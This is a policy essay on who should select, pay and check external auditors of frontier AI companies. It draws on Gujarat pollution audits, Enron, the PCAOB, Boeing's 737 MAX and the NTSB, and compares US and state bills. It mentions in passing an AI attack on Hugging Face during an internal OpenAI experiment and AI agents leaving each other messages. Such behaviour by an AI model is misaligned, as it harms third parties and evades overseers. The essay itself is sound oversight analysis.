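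The best defense of the AI commitments is that they are a beginning. Rosenbacke and colleagues examined fifty older safeguards from many fields and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. Responsible Care did grow stricter, but it took about 13 years to move toward outside verification, and AI companies expect to release several generations of models in far less time.

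## Inspectors paid by those they inspect, and investigators who are not

Outside verification is often less independent than it sounds, because the company that needs a certificate usually chooses and pays the verifier. An inspector who reports bad news may lose the client to a more lenient competitor. Even without bribes, inspectors can learn to be lenient by noticing which of their colleagues keep getting hired.

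Credit ratings show the effect fairly clearly, because some rating agencies are paid by the companies they rate and others by investors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of one agency of each kind. The two agencies' ratings of the same company differed more when the agency paid by companies had more business at stake.

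The usual defense is that auditors need a good reputation. Linda DeAngelo argued in *Auditor Size and Audit Quality* (1981) that a large auditor has little reason to cheat for one client, because exposure would cost it business from all the others. This works when clients want an auditor whom outsiders believe. A company that sells shares does, up to a point, since investors pay more for shares when they trust the accounts. But if the main reader is a regulator who might punish the client, an auditor benefits most from a reputation for leniency.

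### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, the most polluting plants in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Private auditors visit many of them three times a year, measure pollutants in the air and wastewater, and report to the state's pollution regulator. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that typically cost about 40,000 to do properly, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

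Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement in 2009 and 2010. They studied all 473 plants that needed such an audit in two industrial regions. About half, chosen at random, came under new rules with four parts:

- Assignment. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Payment. Auditors received a flat fee from a central pool, set at 45,000 rupees in the first year, which was enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
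- Repeat checks. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to measure a random 20% of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks.
- Pay for accuracy. In the second year, the auditors whose readings best matched the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the engineers took measurements at some of the plants under the old rules, whose auditors did not know that anyone might check their work. The auditors had reported 93% of those plants as within the legal limit for particles in the air, but the engineers found 59% over it. The auditors had placed 73% of the plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, which made them look legal but not suspiciously clean. The engineers found only 19% in that range.

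Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The new rules cut such false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more pollution at the plants under the new ones. The reform therefore changed how auditors behaved, not just which ones got the work.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. (A standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary.) Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The estimate depends partly on a few very high readings at plants under the old rules. Capping the highest 1% of readings lowers it to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings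 were real.

The dirtiest plants had the most to fear from an honest audit, because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. In the year before the trial, it had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten. With a weaker regulator, the same reform might have made the reports honest without reducing pollution.

### Which change deserves the credit

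The trial tested the four changes as a package, so the randomization cannot show how much each one contributed. Other evidence from the trial helps a little:

| Change | Evidence that it mattered by itself |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | None |
| Flat fee from a central pool | None, but extra income alone is an unlikely explanation, since the same firms reported less honestly elsewhere |
| Repeat checks | Tentative: after a recent check, auditors under the old rules reported more accurately |
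| Pay for accuracy | Better, but not experimental: the pollution that auditors reported jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when it began |

The jump is persuasive because reported pollution had been falling at these plants before accuracy pay began and fell again afterward. Still, some other change at the start of the second year might explain it.

Duflo and colleagues expect the parts of the reform to work better together. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable despite the repeat checks. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of taking measurements. And a plant could cancel the effect of higher pay by paying the auditor on the side, unless the auditor feared a check. Anyone who adopts only one part of the reform in another industry cannot assume it will achieve the full 80%.

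### Enron and the inspection of auditors

Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms. In 2000 it earned $25 million for auditing Enron, an energy trading company, and another $27 million for consulting and other work. Enron had been overstating its profits and hiding debt in partnerships, and it went bankrupt in December 2001. Earlier that year Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, had objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained about him, and Andersen took him off Enron matters.

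DeAngelo's argument implies that Andersen should have resisted Enron more than it did. Enron supplied less than 0.6% of Andersen's yearly revenue of about $9.3 billion. Even if standing firm was certain to lose Enron, giving in was a bad bet for Andersen if it had more than a 0.6% chance of destroying the firm. But the partner in charge of the Enron audit had built much of his career on that one client. Everyone in a firm shares its reputation, while losing a client mainly hurts a few people, who often decide what to report.

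The damage to Andersen's reputation did eventually hurt the firm, but that did not help the investors who had relied on Enron's accounts. Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents, a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and its clients left. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then almost nothing of the firm remained.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit, and it put independent directors, not executives, in charge of hiring the auditor. The partner in charge of an audit must be replaced after five years. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that inspects audit firms, sets standards for them and can fine or ban them. It inspects the largest firms every year. The Securities and Exchange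 Commission (SEC) appoints the board's members.

The company still pays its auditor, though, and can keep the same firm indefinitely. Three former SEC chairmen testified in favor of making companies change audit firms regularly, as Duflo and colleagues note, but Congress did not require it.

Audits seem to have improved where the PCAOB's inspectors had access. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, studied foreign companies listed in the United States. Some countries let the inspectors in, and others, including China, kept them out. Auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. Countries that kept inspectors out may differ in other ways, but this comparison is better than comparing audits before and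 after 2002, when much else changed.

PCAOB inspectors, however, found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion in 46% of the audits they inspected in 2023 and 39% in 2024. They choose many audits because they are riskier, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, and a poor audit does not mean the accounts were wrong. Still, these rates are high for a mature profession two decades after the reform.

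Auditors can also cheat their inspectors. Between 2015 and 2017, senior staff at KPMG, another of the largest firms, obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect and used them to improve the files before the inspections. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. In Gujarat, by contrast, auditors knew that someone might check a fifth of their readings, but they didn't know which ones.

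### How Boeing employees certified the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not have enough engineers to examine every part of a new airliner, so the law lets it delegate some of the work to the manufacturer's employees. At Boeing, the FAA used to appoint these employees, and they reported directly to the agency. Under an arrangement that began in 2009, Boeing selected them and they reported to company managers.

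The 737 MAX's engines were larger and farther forward than those on earlier 737s, which could push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software, called MCAS, to push the nose down. It relied on a single sensor at a time. In October 2018 in Indonesia, and again in March 2019 in Ethiopia, the software received false readings and repeatedly forced the nose down until the plane crashed. The crashes killed 346 people.

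The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published its investigation, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, in 2020. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the MCAS flight-control software activated unexpectedly, and judged the result "catastrophic". Some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the agency. Boeing later made MCAS more powerful, and some key FAA officials did not learn of the change. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the employees in this role who responded said they perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen to them if they reported it.

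Publicly paid inspectors also made mistakes. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came five months after the first.

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 changed the arrangement in several ways:

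- The FAA must approve each person whom a manufacturer selects to act for it, and must assign its own advisers to work with them.
- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including software that moves the flight controls without the pilot's input.
- The FAA must check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates certain critical findings.
- A supervisor who interferes with an employee acting for the FAA can face a fine, and manufacturers' employees gained protection as whistleblowers.

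The law left these employees on Boeing's payroll. An expert panel created by the law reported in February 2024 that Boeing had made retaliation harder, but not impossible, by reorganizing the work. Congress did not try to end delegation altogether, which would be very expensive because a company has so much more engineering knowledge than its regulator.

### Investigators who cannot punish

In January 2024, while the panel was finishing its report, a door plug blew off the side of a 737 MAX over Oregon. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported about a month later that four bolts meant to hold it in place had been missing. The NTSB could not fine Boeing or ground aircraft. The FAA grounded the planes and limited how many 737s Boeing could build each month.

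Congress had separated these jobs in 1974, when it took the NTSB out of the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA. An investigator who belongs to the department may have to criticize his own superiors. The NTSB doesn't license aircraft or approve designs, so it never has to admit its own error when it finds that an aircraft should not have flown. It can demand documents and testimony. Its conclusions cannot serve as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, although victims can use the facts its investigators gather. Witnesses therefore have somewhat less reason to speak only through their lawyers.

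The NTSB is not completely independent. It relies on manufacturers and airlines to lend experts to its investigations, and a RAND study, *Safety in the Skies* (2000), warned that these companies are also concerned about lawsuits. The NTSB keeps lawyers and insurers out of its investigations and writes the analysis itself. Its members are also exposed to politics, and President Trump dismissed one in May 2025.

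Aviation has a separate system for mistakes that do not end in a crash. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles Airport, near Washington, and hit a ridge, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The nuclear industry also failed to share a warning before the accident at Three Mile Island.

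The FAA set up a reporting program in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licenses. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began receiving the reports instead. NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing what it learns. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot filed a report within ten days, though the waiver does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. They are not a random sample, so nobody can use them to calculate how common a mistake is, but they can reveal problems such as a confusing chart before they lead to a fatal accident.

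People talk more freely to someone who cannot punish them, but the system still needs penalties. The FAA's waiver is worth having only because the FAA could otherwise impose one. Deliberate violators would have little to fear from a system that only collected reports. Someone also has to act on what investigators learn. After a fuel tank explosion destroyed TWA Flight 800 in 1996, killing 230 people, the NTSB recommended reducing flammable vapor in fuel tanks, but the FAA did not require it until 2008.

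### What the accord leaves open

The six companies that signed the White House accord are due to hire external auditors by December 31, under an arrangement that most resembles Gujarat's before the reform:

| Arrangement | Who selects | Who pays | Who receives the findings | Who checks the inspector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The plant | The plant | The plant and the regulator | The regulator, rarely |
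| Gujarat, new rules | Researchers, at random | A central pool | The plant and the regulator | Engineers who repeat the measurements |
| US company accounts | Independent directors | The company | Directors, with an opinion for the public | The PCAOB |
| 737 MAX certification | Boeing | Boeing | Boeing and the FAA | The FAA |
| US air crashes | The NTSB, from its own staff | Taxpayers | The public | Congress |
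| White House accord | The AI company | The AI company | A committee of the company's board | Nobody specified |

The auditors' job is unclear. Under the accord, they assess whether a company's internal controls are working, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The December statement has each company hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Assessing internal controls is an audit in the usual sense, but monitoring model safety sounds more like testing the models, which takes different skills.

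#### Who selects and who pays

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes, including those for aircraft certification, company accounts, medical software and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. Public bodies did more of the auditing where risks were severe and uncertain, claims were expensive to verify, information was sensitive, and a few companies dominated the market. Frontier AI fits most of that description. Stein and colleagues therefore want public bodies directly involved in safety-critical tests of a model, especially those that look inside it. They would leave governance and security audits, and tests that don't look inside the model, mainly to private firms under public supervision.

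Their study describes what governments do and does not measure how well it works. Aviation ranked high for public involvement, but Boeing's employees still did much of the certifying. Stein and colleagues also estimate that following the recommendation might take hundreds of public employees for auditing in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU, far more than the EU's AI Office has for evaluations.

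A smaller change would be to have the task force, or the government's AI testing center, assign private auditors from an approved list. Companies could pay into a common fund at a rate fixed in advance. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat, because there are few qualified evaluators and companies worry about leaks. But even giving auditors a fixed term that the company could not cut short would remove the simplest way to punish them for an unfavorable report.

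A common fund would not help an evaluator like METR, which took no fee for its Hugging Face investigation but worried about future invitations. Developers can influence such a nonprofit by controlling its access, as they can influence other evaluators through fees, so it would need a right to return. Plans to license private verifiers have not solved the problem either. *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, in AI Frontiers, points out that under most of these plans developers would still select and pay their certifiers.

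#### Who sees the findings

Under the accord, the external auditor reports to an independent committee of the board, which is supposed to make sure the company fixes any problems. This would help if executives were hiding problems from directors, but less so if the directors already knew and preferred to launch. In Gujarat, honest reports mattered because they reached a regulator that could cut off a plant's electricity.

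Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the board and senior executives, and in some cases to regulators. The public would get a summary and the auditor's statement that it is fair. An arbitrator would settle disputes over what to remove. This protects trade secrets reasonably well, but regulators should routinely receive the full report if they are expected to act.

#### Who checks the auditor

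Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord does not define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that designed its controls, or exclude its worst risks from the audit, and still comply. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from stricter entry rules, but the accord does omit these rules. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and could add the rules themselves, but they would then be writing the rules for their own inspectors.

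Brundage and colleagues want an equivalent of the PCAOB, a nonprofit with government-approved standards and the power to revoke auditors' accreditation. Many of its board members would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries. Jay Clayton, who, according to Stan, chairs the White House task force, should know the model well because he ran the SEC from 2017 to 2020.

Brundage and colleagues suggest, among other methods, having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, much as the engineers did in Gujarat. Repeating a test of hacking ability is fairly easy if the company keeps the exact version of the model and its tools. A judgment about a company's safety culture is harder to repeat, and two careful auditors might honestly disagree. A checker could start by repeating a random selection of the tests that have clear results, and tell the auditor only afterward.

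#### An investigator for AI incidents

None of this would replace an independent investigator. Auditors examine what they agreed to examine, and METR's agreement with OpenAI left out the incidents that came before the attack. An AI version of the NTSB would need the legal power to demand records and interview staff, and it should not also approve models. If its conclusions were barred as evidence in lawsuits, as the NTSB's are, engineers might speak more openly about why a test had continued, and victims could still use the facts it found in court.

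Aviation's confidential reporting would be harder to copy. The country has hundreds of thousands of pilots, so removing a name from a report usually hides who made the mistake. Only a few companies train frontier models, and a report about AI agents leaving each other messages could identify the company, and perhaps the team, even without names. Pilots also report partly because they could die in the next crash. An AI engineer with valuable shares has a weaker personal reason to report, so protection from dismissal would matter more than anonymity.

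## Arrangements that divide the work among the three

Under the White House accord, each company chooses its own auditor, who reports to the company's board. Legislators and scholars have proposed alternatives, most of which have elected officials set the goal and outside experts do the testing. The proposals differ on who hires the experts and what happens when they find something wrong.

| Design | Sets the goal | Writes the technical standard | Tests | Pays for the testing | Can stop a release |
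|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory markets | Government | Licensed private regulators | The private regulator | The developer | The private regulator, if the law allows it |
| FRONTIER Act (US House) | Congress | Private verifiers, in plans the Commerce Department approves | The verifier | The developer | The Commerce Secretary, if catastrophe is imminent |
| California's SB 813 and Connecticut's pilot | The state | Private verifiers | The verifier | The developer | Nobody |
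| Senator Warner's S. 5061 | Congress | Unclear | The National Security Agency | Taxpayers, presumably | Nobody |
| Beyer-Jacobs bill (US House) | Congress | Unclear | Testers the government assigns | Unclear | The government, presumably |
| Governor Newsom's expert report | California | Unclear | State-licensed auditors | Unclear | California |
| Senator Kelly's hazard levels | Congress | Federal agencies and national laboratories | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
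| Standards board | The board | The board | Auditors | The companies, as in accounting | Nobody |
| Mandatory insurance | Lawmakers, who require the coverage | Insurers | Insurers, or experts they hire | The developer, through premiums | Insurers, by refusing coverage |

Connecticut's pilot and two California measures that resemble SB 813 are law. The rest are proposals. Federal bills that have not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

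### Licensed private verifiers

Governments find it hard to write detailed technical rules for AI. If they leave the rules to industry, private companies make value judgments that belong to the public. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose a way to avoid both problems. A government would choose the outcome it wants, such as a reasonably low accident rate for driverless cars. It would license private regulators that showed they could achieve that outcome, and require companies to hire one. The private regulators could write requirements, monitor their clients and penalize violations. Hadfield and Clark expect competition among the regulators to produce better tools, such as software that regularly samples a bank's transactions. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which would be a customer in such a market.

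The FRONTIER Act would apply a version of this idea to frontier AI. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026 to replace their June draft. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports it.

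The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would require the largest developers to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. This would apply to developers that have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI in the past three years. The IVO could see unredacted records and systems and talk to staff. At least every six months, it would report to the department and the company at the same time, so the company could not read the report first and ask for changes.

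The IVO has to judge whether the company's safeguards make the expected benefits of its models outweigh their catastrophic risks. This test is roughly the release formula, *p* < *B* / (*B* + *H*). But the bill gives no values for the benefits or the harm, so each IVO would have to supply its own.

Developers would usually choose and pay their independent verification organizations (IVOs), so a developer could look for a lenient one whose assumptions it liked. An AI Frontiers essay from the Institute for Law and AI criticizes this arrangement. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed verifiers, replies that every IVO would have to meet one public standard, and that the government could revoke a verifier's license if its work "does not hold up in the field".

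Losing its license would ruin an IVO, but the government would first have to notice the bad work, and catastrophes are too rare to provide much feedback. The bill also protects IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed, except in cases of willful misconduct. Its best safeguard is the department's power to order a new assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, much like the repeat checks in Gujarat. Letting the department also assign the IVO would answer much of the objection and require only a small change to the text.

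The arrangement would also start slowly. The department would have 180 days to write licensing rules, and developers would have up to a year after the first suitable license to hire an IVO. The first regular report might come two years after the bill became law. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight begins too late unless companies keep records as events happen.

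Cost is a more common complaint. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes industry criticism of the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime". A $5 million audit would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $5 billion, but 10% for one that earns $50 million. Rep. Obernolte's office responded that tying the duties to heavy spending on AI spares smaller developers. That is a good answer for this bill, since even its lighter requirement, a yearly compliance audit, applies only to developers that have spent at least $1 billion in three years.

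#### The states' versions

SB 813 would have given developers some protection from lawsuits over harm if they voluntarily met the standards of a private organization accredited by California's attorney general. AI Frontiers reports that the bill failed, but California later adopted a similar idea. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two laws that create a framework for independent verification organizations (IVOs) and a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). De Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws* notes that neither law bans or audits a model yet, and that the registry need not be fully running until January 1, 2029.

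Connecticut's law lets the state's consumer protection department approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs) for a multiyear pilot. Their certificates would help a company defend itself in court but would not protect it completely. The cost to small developers is a stronger objection here, because a voluntary certificate can become a practical necessity if a jury is likely to think a company without one was careless. The counterargument is that the pilot lets the state see who obtains certificates and what they cost before relying on them more heavily.

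Congress could cut these experiments short. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own new catastrophic-risk duties on developers for audits, transparency and incident reporting. This override has no time limit, unlike the three-year one in the June draft.

### Government review before release

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would have a government agency examine the models. His Secure A.I. Development Act, S. 5061, would require developers to give the National Security Agency a model's weights at least 21 days before release. A company that did not comply would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). The bill text from the U.S. Senate (2026) identifies frontier models by how well they perform tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health,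 so it would cover a dangerous model even if training it took little computing power.

Warner's later bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, provides for an AI Safety Board and 45 days of access. On September 29 he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which any senator can block, and Ted Cruz objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

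The obvious objection is delay. Anthropic's latest internal models came one or two months apart, so a 21-day wait would take up a third or more of the time between models, and a 45-day wait could take up all of it. Supporters can reply that the wait is limited and that a company can prepare its launch while the NSA works. The greater weakness of S. 5061 may be that it penalizes a company for withholding a model but does not appear to let anyone block the model's release.

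The House bill from Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs is tougher. By Kornbluh's account, the government would assign testers to check models before release or broad internal use, so developers could no longer choose a lenient one. Developers would have to prove that their models met safety standards, and they would be liable for reasonably foreseeable injuries. States could add stricter rules.

Under this bill, a company would have to wait for a result before releasing a model, not just for a set date, so delays could be much longer. The government's AI testing center has a budget of about $10 million a year, while the Food and Drug Administration spends $2.1 billion overseeing drugs. Kornbluh's deadlines and default rules would limit the wait, but any default favors one side. Letting the model go on sale when time runs out would repeat the approach of the 1938 drug law, while blocking the sale would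 mean the deadline doesn't help the company.

Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate leaders were also negotiating a bill in September that would have required developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and would have let the government block unsafe models. Companies could have challenged the government's decision in federal court. The senators disagreed about who should test the models, and their talks stalled later that month.

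All these plans depend on officials whom the president can influence. Gadinis (2026) concludes in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve has answered to the White House since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026. A president could therefore have an agency approve everything, or delay the model of a company he disliked.

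In reply, Kornbluh proposes writing specific duties into the statute and letting citizens and state attorneys general sue to enforce them. Such suits would work fairly well against an agency that did nothing, because a court could order it to act, but less well against one that tested every model and always found it safe, because judges are reluctant to overrule technical findings.

### California's stop order and Senator Kelly's hazard levels

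California may create an authority to stop dangerous AI models before Congress does. In September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). An expert report he commissioned goes further. Under its proposals, as Kornbluh describes them, state-licensed auditors would continuously oversee the largest laboratories, which would have to prove that they could shut their models down, and the state could order a dangerous model shut down.

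Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so what happens to the report depends on his successor and the legislature. On December 7 California lawmakers introduced a bill with similar aims, the Assure Act. It would place outside auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models, according to Washenko's *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (2026). It would also let state officials halt training in an emergency, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal.

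A developer could avoid a state stop order by training its next model somewhere else. Supporters can answer that most leading American developers are headquartered in California and would find it hard to leave. The FRONTIER Act would be a bigger obstacle if Congress passed it, because it would bar much of what the Assure Act proposes.

Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona has proposed a scale for interpreting AI test results. Federal science, defense, intelligence and health agencies would define levels of hazard for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and set the safeguards each level requires. The scale is modeled on biosafety rules, which require laboratories to handle more dangerous germs in more secure rooms. The plan would also make companies liable for knowingly hiding serious risks. It is a framework that has not yet become law.

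Hazard levels would be if-then commitments with the force of law. The comparison with germs is imperfect because a model can become more dangerous when someone gives it a new tool, whereas a stored virus stays about as dangerous as it was. The agencies could rate a model together with its tools and repeat the rating when the tools change, but that would require much more testing.

### A standards board or an insurer instead of an agency

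Gadinis proposes that an independent board, rather than the president, write the requirements for frontier laboratories, and that auditors check whether each laboratory has met them. California has begun to register AI auditors, but Gadinis asks what they will be "inspecting against".

His precedent is international accounting. In 1973 the profession's own bodies set up a standards committee in London, which they ran for a quarter of a century. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) then refused to recognize the committee's rules unless the committee changed. In 2001 a new board took over, with full-time members who gave up their ties to accounting firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009 a group of regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board but not its standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to follow those standards.

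The precedent also shows how much such a board depends on government. The accountants reformed their organization because the SEC had something they wanted, and by Gadinis's own reasoning the SEC now answers to the White House. The reform took 28 years, and the board still has no enforcement power. Gadinis responds to the worry about delay by noting that AI laboratories already publish safety frameworks and let outsiders test their models, so a board would mainly have to turn existing practice into requirements.

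AI Frontiers prefers mandatory liability insurance. An insurer has a reason to investigate properly that a certifier paid by the developer doesn't, because the insurer loses its own money if it misjudges the developer's risk. Safer developers would also pay lower premiums.

The worst losses would be too large to insure. Suppose a policy pays at most 100 and a disaster would do damage of 1,000. If the chance of disaster is 1%, the insurer's expected payout is 1, while the expected harm to society is 10. The premium reflects only a tenth of the expected harm, and the insurer has no financial reason to care about the rest.

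Defenders reply that lawmakers could require AI companies to cover one another's excess losses, as reactor owners do under the Price-Anderson Act. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Weil (2024) also proposes that courts award punitive damages after a smaller accident that could easily have become an uninsurable one. Insurers would then have to account for near misses when setting premiums. Both ideas narrow the gap, but neither can make a company or its insurer pay more than it owns. Small developers might also struggle to buy coverage unless the law exempted them or let them buy less.

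### A dispute ten days before launch

Suppose an evaluator discovers on day 1 that a new model can break into the control systems of a regional power grid. The company plans to launch the model on day 11 and says the test was unrealistic because the evaluator had switched off the model's safeguards. Under the accord, the evaluator could tell a committee of the company's board, and the company would decide. Four other designs would handle the dispute as follows. The FRONTIER Act sets the deadlines in its column, but the timing in the last two columns is illustrative.

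| Day | FRONTIER Act | Warner's S. 5061 | Beyer-Jacobs bill | Mandatory insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The IVO judges whether catastrophe is imminent | The NSA has had the weights for 11 days | The assigned tester reports the finding | The company tells its insurer |
| 2–4 | If it is, the IVO must tell the Commerce Secretary by day 4 | The NSA may repeat the test | The company disputes the finding or adds safeguards | The insurer asks its own experts |
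| 5–10 | The Secretary may block the launch; if the danger isn't imminent, the IVO's report is due by day 8 | Officials can warn the company | The tester checks the company's answer | The insurer raises the premium or refuses coverage |
| 11 | Launch, unless the Secretary has acted | Launch, if the company wishes | No launch unless the company has proved its case | Launch, if the company has coverage |
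| Who decides | The IVO, then the Secretary | The company | The government | The insurer, then the company |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the outcome depends largely on whether the IVO uses the word "imminent". If it does, and the Secretary serves a provisional order on day 7, the launch stops at once. If the company asks for a hearing on day 8, the Secretary must decide by day 38 and show adequate evidence for the order. The order would expire by day 45 unless the Secretary replaced it with a final one, which lasts 90 days and is renewable. The company could not go to court before the final order, except to claim that the law was unconstitutional, so for several weeks the official who stopped the launch would also judge the complaint about it.

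If the IVO thinks the danger is serious but not imminent, it has a week to report that its earlier approval no longer holds, so the report arrives on day 8. The company's reply is due on day 15, the IVO's opinion of that reply on day 22, and the company's response to the department on day 29. By then, the model would have been on sale since day 11. The Secretary could still step in after reading the report, but would have only three days before the launch. An IVO that wanted to keep its client would have a reason to describe the danger as not imminent.

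Warner's bill gives the government the earliest access to the model but the least power to respond. Under the 45-day rule in his later bill, officials would have had the model for 35 days by day 1, which might be long enough to settle the factual dispute before the company announced a date. If they found a danger and the company ignored them, they would need another legal power to stop it, such as the export control law that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June. The FRONTIER Act would forbid using other laws this way by making its own procedure the only way for the executive branch to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

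Beyer and Jacobs put the burden of proof on the company, so it can't launch a model while a dispute with the evaluator is unresolved. This protects the public if the evaluator is right. But a mistaken evaluator could keep customers waiting for a safe model, so the company needs a quick appeal to someone other than the evaluator.

An insurer could set a price without resolving the disputed facts. If it thought the evaluator was probably right, it might raise its estimate of the risk from 1% to 5%. With a policy limit of 100, its expected payout would then rise from 1 to 5. A company that expected to earn 10 from the launch would pay the higher premium and go ahead, even though the expected harm to society would be 50.

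Two of the other designs would help with different parts of the dispute. Under Kelly's hazard levels, everyone would know on day 1 what safeguards a model with this ability needed. They could disagree only about whether the model had the ability and whether the safeguards worked. A standards board could have ruled in advance on whether evaluators should test with safeguards switched off. Neither design would determine what happened on day 11 unless a law gave someone the authority to decide.

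### Models used only inside the company

S. 5061 would probably not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, because it ties its 21-day period to when a model enters commerce. That appears to leave purely internal use outside the NSA's authority. Connecticut's certificates also give a company little reason to have an internal model examined, since their benefit is a better defense in court.

The FRONTIER Act explicitly covers internal use. The IVO must assess that use, and large developers must send the government a summary of its risks, normally every three months. The Secretary can suspend internal use or halt a model's development. The Assure Act would also cover development. Under the Beyer-Jacobs bill, testers would check a model before "broad" internal use. That would cover a company giving a new model to all its engineers, but perhaps not a small team's experiment like the one OpenAI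 ran in July. Insurance could cover such an experiment if the law required a policy from the start of training, and Hugging Face could then have claimed from an insurer.

The FRONTIER Act also has a gap, because its threshold of 10^26 operations, the same as California's and New York's, already fits the most advanced models poorly. The department could raise that threshold by regulation, but only Congress could lower it to close the gap.
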